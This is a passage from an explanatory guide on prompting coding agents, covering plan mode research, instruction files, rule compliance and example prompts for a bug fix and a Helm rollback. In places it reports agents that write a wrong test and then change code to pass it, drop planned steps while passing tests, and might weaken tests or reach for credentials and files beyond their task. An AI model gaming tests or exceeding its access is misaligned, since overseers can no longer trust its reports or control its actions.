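The standard plan also led to some failures. GPT-5 mini solved 34 problems without a plan that it had missed with the standard one. Most of this difference was chance, since it had failed only 4 of them in all three of its runs with the plan. Devstral-small solved 28 such problems, 16 of which it had failed in all three runs. In such cases, the models had typically followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, written an incorrect test and then repeatedly changed the code to pass it. Without that instruction, they went straight to the right fix,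 perhaps helped by having seen it in training.

The same randomness explains the apparent gain of five problems for DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers kept only the problems on which its three standard runs agreed, the resolve rate was 38.3% with the standard order and 38% with the new one.

Liu and colleagues also measured how closely each run followed its plan, with a score between 0 and 1. It multiplies three fractions and takes the cube root:

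score = (*C* × *O* × *F*)^(1/3).

*C* is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out, in any order. *O* is the share whose first occurrences come in the planned order. *F* is the number of planned steps divided by the sum of that number and the number of other kinds of step the agent added. An agent that reads the code, edits it and submits has done two of the four planned steps, so *C* and *O* are both 0.5, *F* is 1 and the score is 0.63. An agent that does all four but writes its test before reading the code scores 0.91.

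Solved problems had significantly higher plan-compliance scores than unsolved ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction step on easy bugs and follow the whole plan on hard ones, so high compliance was partly a sign of a difficult problem. Comparing results under different plans is therefore better evidence of whether a plan helps than comparing runs that followed the plan with runs that didn't.

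The models tested are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The check on SWE-bench Pro is also weak evidence, because it used only 31 problems, and each had already been solved by at least one model with the standard plan, which favours that plan. More importantly, no person read or approved the plans, and they contained no file names, risks or facts about the bug. The experiment shows that the order and completeness of general working instructions can matter, but it can't show whether a user should spend ten minutes reviewing a plan for an order export.

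### What reviewing a plan achieves

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) studied plans that people reviewed. Sixteen developers each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. One feature moved deleted bookmarks to a trash folder from which users could restore them. The other let users arrange and pin the bookmarks in a list.

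Each developer used the agent's own plan mode for one feature and a new tool, Waypoint, for the other. Waypoint lists the plan's assumptions, decisions and completion criteria separately, and marks which assumptions the agent has confirmed in the code. The reviewer can attach a comment to any passage instead of describing its location in a chat message. Further instructions tell the agent to record evidence for each criterion as it works.

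After a developer accepted a plan, the researchers had the agent carry it out without further human help. They also ran the agents 16 times without a plan.

| Measure | Native plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate requests, questions and approvals | 54 | 83 |
| Accepted commitments that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
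| Average number of test cases added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Average time to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of carrying it out | $3.29 | $4.15 |

The commitments in the third row are changes that a developer requested during review and that the accepted plan included. One developer, for example, wanted the trash folder to keep bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days were left, and the finished software did both. Another asked for a shared layer of code so that the agent would not have to change 83 places individually. The agent created the layer but connected only one place to it, and changed the others individually across 34 files.

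Six of the seven commitments that agents dropped in native plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages. Waypoint's instructions for the execution stage cover that kind of work, so the higher share may be due as much to those instructions as to the review. The two sets of commitments also differ in content, and they come from only 13 developers. The figures suggest that an approved plan needs follow-up, but they don't isolate the effect of a better review screen.

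All 48 implementations, including the 16 without a plan, passed every test of the feature they were meant to add. Planned implementations could not have scored higher than unplanned ones, so these results don't show that planning was useless.

The tests also left out much of the work, covering the database and the programming interface but not the screens or the search process. One run in native plan mode passed every test even though the agent had stopped after the server side without building the planned web and mobile screens, and its code failed the project's type check. The tests didn't check requirements that a developer added during review, such as the 30-day limit, because these weren't in the original ticket.

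Equal scores don't support planning either. Both tickets were clear and stated what was out of scope, and the agents evidently didn't need a plan to produce the tested behaviour for tickets like these. The researchers did not trace commitments in the runs without a plan because those runs had none. To find out whether planning is useful, researchers would have to start from vaguer requests and have the same people judge the finished software without knowing which versions had a plan.

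Developers said they were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised than the native plan, with average ratings of 3.88 and 3.38 out of 5. Their scores on a short quiz about the project and the plan did not differ significantly. A clearer plan can apparently make reviewers more confident without measurably improving their understanding.

### Is plan mode becoming obsolete?

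Nadeem (2026) argues in *Plan mode is dead* that plan mode is obsolete, after building a product on the opposite belief. The product, Nuanced, was a desktop application in which the user and the agent agreed on a lasting written plan before any code existed. Early users showed little interest in those plans. Nadeem's explanation begins with the two purposes of plan mode, which are to give the agent precise instructions and to help people understand what they are building.

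Better models weaken the case for the first purpose, because people no longer have to spell out decisions that an agent can make reliably. Nadeem thinks the second purpose matters more than ever but that a long plan serves it badly, because machine-written text is tiring to read. Nuanced added a guided tour of its plans to help, but this only gave users more to read. The fixed order of planning, approval and building also didn't suit how people think, because they often change their minds about what they want after seeing the first version of a feature.

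*Plan Mode Is A Trap* (Kellogg, 2026) adds that planning tempts people into needless complexity. Some products have also cut back their planning features. Ronacher says that the coding agent Amp was removing its plan mode. *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI made Codex's `update_plan` tool, which is separate from plan mode, optional in August 2026. In *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?*, a forum thread about Google's Antigravity, one user missed the explicit button, while another wanted to switch planning off because their prompts already contained a plan.

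Anthropic's lesson, by contrast, recommends starting every session in plan mode. It argues that without a written plan, colleagues have nothing to review until the code is finished, when changing course is slow, whereas a document is easy to edit. Teams can also save the approved plan and compare the final change with it. Kipruto and colleagues make a related case for plan mode in Gemini CLI, which lets the agent stop and ask about a choice instead of guessing.

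These recommendations come from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic says that with a solid plan the agent often finishes in a single pass, but it offers no comparison with runs that had no plan. New interactive sessions in its own product normally start in auto mode rather than plan mode, with the classifier reviewing the agent's actions. A user can also approve a plan and then let the agent carry it out in auto mode.

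Nadeem's evidence comes from one failed product with unusually long plans and a rigid sequence, so it is weaker evidence against a one-page plan. The Karakeep runs give some support to the point about better models, since agents there met the requirements of clear tickets without planning. But even a stronger model can't tell from the code that the shop's accountants use UTC or that the owner wants a 30-day trash folder.

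The complaint that users don't read plans is harder to answer. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or went through the review quickly, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" when an agent kept asking for confirmation. An unread plan can still organise the agent's work, but it gives the user no control over that work.

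The dispute is therefore partly about how serious a mistake would be. In the Karakeep study, carrying out a plan in the native workflow took 15 minutes and cost about three dollars on average. If a change is easy to throw away, the user may learn more from a rough first version than from a written plan. If the change moves customer data or alters an interface that other companies use, it is better to discover a misunderstanding before the agent makes the change.

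### When to plan and when to start directly

A plan review, like a question, has to save more time than it takes. If a wrong approach would take an hour to discover and undo, an 8.2-minute review, the average in native plan mode, has to prevent such a mistake in more than 14% of tasks. An 18.0-minute review has to prevent one in more than 30%. A user who only skims the plan will prevent fewer mistakes, so a task may justify a careful review or no review, but not a skim.

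| Task | Approach |
|---|---|
| A rename, a formatting change or a bug with an obvious repair | Start directly. |
| A routine job that a standing instruction file already describes | Start directly. |
| A debugging session with many small adjustments | Start directly and check each result. |
| An idea that is vague but cheap to try | Ask for a disposable first version. |
| A feature that touches the database, the server and the screens | Plan first. |
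| A change in unfamiliar code, or one that other teams depend on | Plan first and ask what the agent could not check. |
| A data migration or another change that is hard to reverse | Plan first, then approve the risky steps one at a time. |
| An operation on a live system | Plan the exact commands and targets, and limit the agent's access. |

Several of these rows follow the vendors' advice. xAI recommends planning for ambiguous designs, unclear requirements and major restructuring, and skipping it for clear changes that have only one sensible route. OpenAI's guide also recommends turning planning off for simple tasks, according to *Planning Mode in Practice* (Vaughan, 2026), which adds routine jobs and debugging sessions to the tasks that don't need it. The practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed already worked this way, sending small changes straight to the agent and planning more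 when the task was large, sensitive or unfamiliar. No controlled study has compared these rules, so they are best treated as working experience.

A detailed task prompt may make a separate plan unnecessary. An agent's plan for the login limiter, for example, would mostly repeat the prompt.

### How to review a plan properly

The easiest way to get a careful review is to ask for a plan that needs less reading. One interviewee would read no more than a page before accepting, which is a reasonable limit to put in the prompt:

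> Read the code, then write a plan of at most one page in `plan.md`. Don't change anything else yet. Start with the decisions I'm most likely to disagree with, and give the main alternative you rejected for each. List the assumptions the plan depends on, and after each one, name the file that confirms it or write "not checked". Then list the files that will change, the order of work, the risks and how you'll prove the changes work. Say if the plan leaves out anything I asked for. Wait for my approval.

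This follows Waypoint in separating decisions from routine detail and confirmed assumptions from guesses. It also gives the user a file to edit, which Ronacher prefers to a plan inside the tool. The combination is untested as a prompt.

Before reading the plan, the user can write down the two or three results that matter most, then check whether the plan covers each one. This is harder after reading the plan, because a fluent list of steps can easily seem complete. For the order export, the results might be that refunds appear, that the total matches the sales report and that only the accounts team can download the file. The sample plan above leaves out the download restriction.

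The reviewer's time is best spent on what the agent could not have known. One interviewee described a plan that depended on a network connection that another team's wiki ruled out. Another said that some constraints were unwritten and known only to a colleague. Assumptions marked "not checked" and confident statements about systems outside the project are good places to look for such constraints.

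Anthropic suggests asking the agent what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options it rejected. The answers are useful if they change the plan. Asking "Is this safe?" invites reassurance. It is more useful to ask "What happens to a download when the month has no orders?", because the user can add the answer to the tests.

Corrections should be equally concrete. If the user writes "Think more about deleted items", the agent has to decide what was wrong. "Keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days and show the days remaining" specifies what the agent should build and what the user can check afterwards.

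The approval itself deserves a moment's care. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab at the approval prompt accepts the plan, although the same keys leave plan mode at other times. The first approval option usually starts the work in auto mode, so a user who wants to inspect each edit has to choose the second. When the work is to begin, the instruction can be short:

> Carry out `plan.md`. Reread it before each numbered step. If you have to depart from it, record the change and the reason in the file. If the change would affect a file or behaviour that the plan doesn't mention, stop and tell me first. When you finish, go through the plan line by line and show evidence that each item is done, or say that it isn't.

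Rereading the plan is a low-effort version of the reminders that helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though those reminders repeated a general workflow rather than a plan for one task. Recording departures from the plan follows Anthropic's advice to update it together with the code.

The final comparison is the step an agent is most likely to skip. One developer in the Waypoint study used native plan mode and had the agent add a last step to compare the result with every requirement in the ticket. The accepted plan included this step, but the run ended without it. The user should therefore do the comparison themselves, or give the plan and the finished change to a fresh agent whose only job is to list the differences.

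## How long and detailed the instructions should be

A prompt that followed all the advice so far could run to several pages. Experiments on long prompts suggest that content matters more than length, which has little effect in itself. Some sentences that look harmless slow the agent down or worsen its results.

### Results, facts and orders

Details about the result, such as the desired behaviour in a bug report, make clear which of several reasonable outcomes the user wants. Such details do harm when they specify things the user doesn't care about, such as the name of an internal function, and so rule out a simpler solution.

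Facts the agent can't find for itself are worth including, such as that a company's warehouse scanners depend on the search function. If the instructions also repeat facts it could look up, those may go out of date as the code changes.

Instructions on how to do the work are useful when the process itself matters, as in a data migration. Otherwise, the user is choosing a method before the agent has read the code, and the agent may follow it even when another would suit the code better.

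When an agent fails with long instructions, the cause may be a missing fact rather than the length. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents always succeeded with a compact description and never with a verbose one, but the verbose description lacked the exact identifiers the task required. The paper concludes that completeness determines whether an agent succeeds and that length is secondary.

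Instructions on how to work can make agents use far more tokens without improving their results. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) compared different wordings of the same tasks on six open models. When told to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one, the models used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens. They succeeded in 95.2% of 878 runs with this instruction, compared with 96.5% of runs with the ordinary prompt. The tasks were easy for these models, so the comparison is weak evidence about hard design problems, where weighing alternatives may justify the extra tokens.

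Telling the models to think deeply multiplied the amount of reasoning by 1.6 to 2.2, and asking for certainty multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.9. Only wording that widened the task's scope led consistently to larger code changes. Repeating the whole task word for word added almost no work, which again suggests that the amount of work depends on what the prompt says rather than how long it is.

### A long prompt cut down

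This prompt contains all three kinds of detail:

> You are a world-class engineer with 20 years of experience in TypeScript and React. Before you do anything, read the README, everything in `docs/` and every file in `src/`. Think very hard. Develop three different approaches, compare their trade-offs and implement the best one. Customers should be easier to find on the orders page, so the search should ignore capitals and accents, and "jose" should find "José". Open `src/orders/search.ts`, find `findOrders` and call `toLowerCase()` on the search text before the filter. Order numbers must still match exactly, because the warehouse scanners use the same search. Write clean, maintainable code. Improve anything else you notice along the way. Run the full test suite after every edit and be absolutely certain that everything works.

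A version half as long does the job better:

> Make the search on the orders page ignore capitals and accents in customer names, so that "jose" finds "José". Order numbers must still match exactly, because the warehouse scanners use the same search. Add tests for both cases and leave unrelated code alone. Run `npm test -- search` while you work. The full suite takes 25 minutes, so run it once at the end.

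The worst sentence in the long version is the precise instruction to use `toLowerCase()`. It would turn a search for "José" into "josé", which no longer matches the stored name, and it does nothing about accents. It would also change the order numbers that the scanners send. An agent would have to ignore the step to produce the result the user described.

"Improve anything else" encourages unrelated changes. Asking for three approaches, hard thinking and certainty is likely to create more work for the agent without making this small change more reliable. The prompt doesn't need to mention TypeScript, because the agent can see that the project uses it, and "clean, maintainable code" is too vague to guide any particular choice.

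The short version also adds that the full suite takes 25 minutes. The agent could otherwise learn this only by running the suite, so that one sentence may prevent several long waits.

### What standing instruction files do

A standing instruction file adds the same text to every task, which makes it a convenient way to study extra detail. The largest of these experiments, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026), tested four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks. The new tasks came from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Each agent worked on the new tasks without a file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' file.

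| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3 30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the model-written files lowered the resolve rate by about 2 points and the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Neither change is statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file is significant. Model-written files raised the average cost by 23% on these tasks and by 20% on SWE-bench. The developers' files raised it by about 19%.

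The agents acted on the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. Most of this extra work wasn't needed to solve the task, but it explains much of the cost. Removing the section on testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 16% on SWE-bench and 21% on the new tasks, with no significant change in its resolve rate.

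Most model-written files included an overview of the project, but agents with a file took no fewer steps to reach the relevant code. The overviews mostly repeated the project's documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation and retested three of the agents, the model-written files raised the resolve rate by 2.7 points on average. File length had no clear relation to success or cost.

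These tests measure only part of what the files are for. For example, a file may require log messages in a certain format, but following that rule won't raise an agent's score on a benchmark that doesn't check the format.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no effect on success with newer models. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study used only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, so it would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri also read the near misses and found that the agents failed because of faulty engineering, not because they lacked a fact the file could have supplied.

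A warning in the file for a project called opshin that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did seem to save time. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its input. Attempts with the file were also about 23% shorter. These figures come from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned in advance.

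Effects like this may explain why *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that an AGENTS.md file cut both average output and average running time by about 20%, rather than increasing them. Instructions that help an agent avoid slow steps can save work, whereas instructions to do more testing and reading add to it.

Testing the file may improve it. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that guidance revised through repeated trials beat both a fixed file and no file on SWE-bench Verified, over 6,000 attempts. Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, tried this with one project's history and couldn't separate the gain from ordinary variation between runs. Few teams have enough past tasks to tune a file this way, so most will have to judge for themselves what to include.

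### How many rules an agent can follow

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence and lists of required and forbidden words. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often an essay obeyed all of them:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
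| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Perfect compliance is a strict standard. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all *N* with probability *p*^*N*. At 99% per rule, that gives 90% for 10 rules, 67% for 40 and 45% for 80. By the same formula, Claude Sonnet 5's results correspond to 99.4% per rule with 10 rules but only 96.5% with 40, even though the rules added later were easier on average. So the model had more chances to fail when given more rules, and it also seems to have followed each one less reliably.

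Formatting the rules as a list, a table or plain prose made little consistent difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, and did much worse with tables and prose than with a list once there were 40 rules.

Agents that write code often drop some of the rules they are given. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, spread over the places where a real agent finds instructions. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied, and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the most. All of them did worse on rules that went against the models' default behavior, by 5.8 points on average. Those are the rules worth writing down, because an agent would often have followed the others anyway.

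The percentages are rough, since a language model judged most of the rules and agreed with human reviewers on only 69% of a sample. The experiment also didn't vary the number of rules, so it can't show how much a shorter list would help.

*ANCHOR* (2026) tested whether agents met every constraint when making realistic changes to existing projects. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, meeting them all on 19.0% of the tasks. Adding the constraints lowered its task completion rate only slightly, from 45.3% to 43.6%.

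The length of the file around a rule appears to affect compliance much less than the number of rules does. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) put one simple rule in CLAUDE.md files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines: begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% of its functions, respectively, and the differences are within the range of chance. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the middle or bottom also had no detectable effect.

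Compliance did fall as the agent worked on one task, building an analytics page. It marked 98% of the components among the first three functions it wrote, 66% among the next twelve and 14% among the rest. Another task showed no steady decline, and McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs confirming. But it fits the results in Harness-IF, where 77% of the broken rules were failures to do something required, though largely because most of the rules were of that kind.

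For a rule like this one, a check at the end of the task works better than stating the rule more forcefully in the prompt. A short script can list every function that lacks the comment. A system called ContextCov turns the rules in AGENTS.md into such checks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. Once a formatter or test enforces a rule, the prompt often needs only the command that runs that check.

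Very long jobs may also need several prompts. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment that merged the requirements for every step of a command-line task into one instruction. The amount of work stayed the same, but agents no longer solved 9 of 25 tasks within the original turn limit. This seems to conflict with the finding that models do worse when requirements arrive late. Users can allow for both findings by splitting the work into stages that can each be finished and checked, and putting everything that affects a stage in its prompt.

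### When instructions conflict

The more instructions an agent has, the more likely it is that two of them conflict. A smaller experiment in Harness-IF suggests that users can't rely on their latest message to take priority. The experiment tested four conflicts on nine older models. On average, instructions in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message tied exactly, ahead of tool descriptions and descriptions of reusable skills, but the order varied from model to model.

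Contradictory instructions also don't reliably make an agent stop and ask. McMillan added a second file that prohibited comments inside functions, which contradicted the `// @tracked` rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 63.7% of its functions without the contradiction and 64.1% with it.

Old instructions can conflict with the code. If a file names a test folder that no longer exists, the damage is limited because the command fails, which alerts the agent to the problem. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes agents that hit such an error, recover and still deliver a correct fix after extra work. Following an outdated convention causes no such error. In an experiment by Xu and Wu, cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90% of their choices.

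*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this to how developers train models. Models learn to rank instructions above text that their tools return, which protects them from malicious commands hidden in web pages and files. An instruction file counts as an instruction, while the code the agent reads arrives as tool output. The proposed remedy is a sentence in the user's own instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence when the two disagree. This suits a project whose code is up to date, but not one that is still moving old code to a new convention.

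If a task needs an exception to a rule, the prompt should name that rule, for example: "The ban on new packages in AGENTS.md doesn't apply to this task. You may add `csv-parse`."

### Specifications written before the code

Some developers write much more before the work starts. In specification-driven development, the developer and the agent first write a document describing the intended behaviour. The developer reviews it, and the agent then builds from it. Spec Kit, Kiro and Tessl are tools for this.

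*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) gives the main argument for working from a written specification. When a developer explains a feature in a chat, the explanation is lost when the session ends, so colleagues can't review it and later agents can't read it. A specification keeps the explanation available to both. Writing one used to take too long for most projects, but an agent can now draft it in minutes. The paper also says nobody knows whether these specifications avoid the problems of earlier attempts to write the specification first.

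*Introducing Consort* (2026) distinguishes three levels of commitment to a specification. A team can agree on the specification and then move on to the code, keep it up to date as the code changes, or treat it as the original from which an agent generates the code. The account behind this distinction warns that the method helps with some problems and is only overhead on others.

There are few controlled comparisons, and much of the evidence comes from single projects. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes one in which an agent refined a specification 14 times, built the program and then checked it against the specification 17 times. The agent fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. Without a second version built from an ordinary prompt, there is no way to tell how many defects the method prevented, found or caused.

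*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) studied about 70 people who wrote code with a language model under several conditions. The researchers changed the requirements partway through. The specifications still helped after the researchers accounted for how many prompts and words each person wrote and what the prompts were for, so people did not do better merely because they wrote more. This supports stating requirements explicitly, but it doesn't show that a long document does better than a short one that states the same requirements, or that a formal review is worth the time.

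For now, a specification should be treated like a plan. It is most useful when several people or sessions will rely on it. For a change to one search box, the short prompt above is already the specification.

### What 400,000 sessions show about precision

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is probably the most widely cited evidence that precise prompts produce better results. It analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

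In the analysis, Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. The analysis has no separate measure of how precise a prompt was.

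Claude also judged from the transcript whether the person had achieved their goal. To count as a verified success, a session also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions and at least partial success in 77%. For people rated intermediate or higher, the rates were 28% to 33% and 91% to 92%. These rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users in the same broad group of occupations.

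Vamsi (2026), in *Claude Code Best Practices*, turns this into lessons for users and says of the gap between good and bad sessions, "It was behaviour." The data can't establish that, because people who understand a problem not only write more precise prompts but also choose more sensible goals, notice wrong answers and know what to try next. A novice who copied an expert's phrasing would still lack those other skills.

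The expertise and success scores also come from the same transcript, so the same events can affect both. A user who asks Claude to run the tests gets a higher expertise rating, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. A session that goes badly gives Claude more reasons to correct the user, which lowers the expertise rating. Some of the association could therefore appear even if precision had no effect.

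To test the effect of precision, researchers would have to have the same people write prompts for similar tasks, and randomly assign which prompts should be precise and which loose. The experiments that remove information from a fixed prompt are closer to this, and they show that some details raise the success rate. Anthropic calls its findings preliminary, and it left out non-interactive sessions, where a prompt has to work without follow-up.

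### What the vendors now advise leaving out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts than its older models needed. A prompt should describe a good result, the constraints, the available evidence and what the final answer should contain, and let the model choose how to reach that result. The guide warns against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt, because such prompts often prescribe the process in too much detail. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's newer guide for ordinary users of ChatGPT and Codex gives the same advice: "Describe a process when the process itself matters."

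The success criterion still belongs in the instructions. For coding agents, OpenAI still wants developers to be explicit about tests, acceptance criteria, reusing existing code, and when the agent should continue or ask for help.

Anthropic gives similar advice about facts in the prompt Claude Code uses to generate a CLAUDE.md file. Gloaguen and colleagues report that Anthropic asks only for a high-level overview and warns against listing parts of the project that are easy to discover. The models included overviews anyway, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in every file it wrote.

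A post on GPT-6 Astra archived by the newsletter The Code goes further and suggests rechecking every line of AGENTS.md. Its example is a file that makes the agent read a stack of documents before each edit, which is excessive for fixing a typo. It adds that several models may read the same file, and guidance that helps a smaller model may hold back a stronger one. This agrees with the planning experiments, in which a general four-step procedure helped older models. The vendors don't publish comparisons to support their advice on length, but the results on reasoning costs and instruction files mostly support it.

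### A test for each sentence

A user can edit a long prompt by asking one question about each sentence: would the agent act differently, or wrongly, without it?

| Sentence | Without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Write clean, maintainable code." | The agent would probably do the same. | Cut |
| "The project uses TypeScript." | The agent would see this in the first file. | Cut |
| "Develop three approaches and compare them." | The agent would work differently, but probably no worse. | Cut, unless the design is in doubt |
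| "The warehouse scanners use the same search." | The agent might break the scanners. | Keep |
| "The full suite takes 25 minutes." | The agent might run it after every edit. | Keep |
| "Start every function with `// @tracked`." | The agent would never do it. | Keep, and add a check |
| "Don't open `.env`." | The agent might open it, and the result wouldn't show it. | Keep, and block access |

The question has two parts because, as the third row shows, an instruction can change what the agent does without improving the result, in which case it only adds cost.

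The last row needs a different standard, because the agent may leave the file alone in most runs without being told. For limits like this, the user should consider how bad it would be if the agent did touch the file, and keep the sentence even if it usually changes nothing.

If it isn't clear whether the agent would find a fact by itself, it is usually better to keep the fact in the prompt. An unnecessary fact adds a few words, while a missing one can send the whole run in the wrong direction. If it isn't clear whether an instruction on how to work is needed, it is usually better to leave it out, because a wrong instruction can also misdirect the whole run.

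## Assembling a prompt, testing it and tracing failures

A user can also expand a rough draft of a prompt by asking what an agent would get wrong if a particular sentence were missing. The two example prompts below are for invented services, and nobody has measured how much better they work than their drafts.

### Illustration: a bug fix in a web service

First draft:

> Customers keep losing their phone numbers when they edit their profile. Please fix it.

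Finished prompt:

> Fix `PATCH /profile`, which deletes a customer's phone number when the request changes only another field. A field left out of the request should keep its stored value. A field sent as `null` should still be cleared, because customers remove their number that way.
>
> Don't edit existing tests or change the response format, which the mobile app reads. Use only the test database that `make test-db` starts. Don't try to recover lost numbers.
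>
> Before you edit the code, add tests that send these requests to the real route for a customer with the name "Ana" and the phone number "555-0100":
> - `{"name": "Eva"}` changes the name and keeps the number.
> - `{"phone": null}` keeps the name and removes the number.
> - `{"name": "Eva", "phone": "555-0199"}` changes both.
>
> If all three already pass, keep the tests, change nothing else and tell me. Otherwise, fix the code until `make test` passes, with at most five revisions. End with the output of the last run, or say which tests still fail.

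| Addition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The route and the kind of request | The draft could also describe a fault in the web form. |
| What happens to omitted fields | This is the desired behaviour. |
| What happens to `null` | The simplest repair, ignoring empty values, would stop customers from removing a number. |
| No edits to existing tests | The agent could otherwise make a failing test pass by weakening it. |
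| The mobile app | The agent can't see the app's code from this project. |
| Test database only, no recovery | An agent could read "losing their phone numbers" as a request to repair customer data. |
| Three cases on the real route | They define the end point and cover behaviour that already works. |
| Permission to change nothing | A colleague may have fixed the bug. |
| Five revisions and the output | The run has a limit, and the user gets evidence. |

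### Illustration: a rollback of one staging release

The second task uses Helm, a program that installs software on a cluster of servers and numbers each revision. First draft:

> The new staging release is broken. Roll it back.

Finished prompt:

> Roll back the Helm release `search` in the namespace `staging` on the cluster `shop-staging`, from revision 42 to revision 40. Revision 41 has the same fault. Neither 41 nor 42 changed the database.
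>
> Change no other release, namespace, cluster or database. Use only the login that is already set up.
>
> 1. Run `helm history search -n staging --kube-context shop-staging`. Continue only if 42 is the current revision and 40 has app version 3.8.1.
> 2. Run `helm rollback search 40 -n staging --kube-context shop-staging --wait --timeout 5m`.
> 3. Run the command from step 1 again. It should show a new revision, 43, described as "Rollback to 40".
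> 4. Run `./check-staging search`, which sends requests for five minutes. It should report version 3.8.1 and no failed requests.
>
> If anything differs from this, stop and report it. Don't retry or attempt another repair. End with the output of every command.

| Addition | Reason |
|---|---|
| Release, namespace and cluster | "The new staging release" fits any service that someone updated recently. |
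| Revision 40, and the fault in 41 | Without a number, Helm returns to the previous revision, which is also broken. |
| No database changes | Helm doesn't reverse these, so the old code might not work with a changed database. |
| Limits and login | They rule out wider repairs and a search for other credentials. |
| Step 1 | A colleague may have released something since the user wrote the prompt. |
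| `--wait` and the time limit | Without `--wait`, Helm can report success before the service is ready. |
| Revision 43 | The agent might otherwise take the new number for an error. |
| Five minutes of requests | A service can start correctly and still fail when people use it. |
| Stop rule and output | Staging can stay broken while a person decides what to do. |

A login that can reach only the `staging` namespace would enforce most of these limits whatever the agent did.

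### Asking for a restatement before the run

The author of a prompt can easily overlook a gap because they already know what they meant. A colleague or a fresh agent has only the text to go on:

> Don't carry out the task below. Using only its text, tell me the required result, what may and may not change, and what would prove that the work is finished. List everything you had to assume.

The user should write down their own answers first, then compare. A reader of the rollback draft would probably give "the previous version" as the target, and the user would notice that this means revision 41. Some assumptions, such as the programming language, are harmless because the project settles them.

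Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets a stricter standard for test tasks: two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether a result passes. The user can describe a possible result and ask two readers whether it meets the prompt. For the bug fix, the result might be "Changing the name keeps the phone number, but sending `null` returns an error." Both should say it fails. If they disagree, the success criterion needs revision.

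If the prompt omits a rule, a restatement can reveal the omission only when the user compares it with their own list. Agreement between two sessions of one model is also weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because both sessions may fill a gap in the prompt with the same guess.

### Reading the record of a failed run

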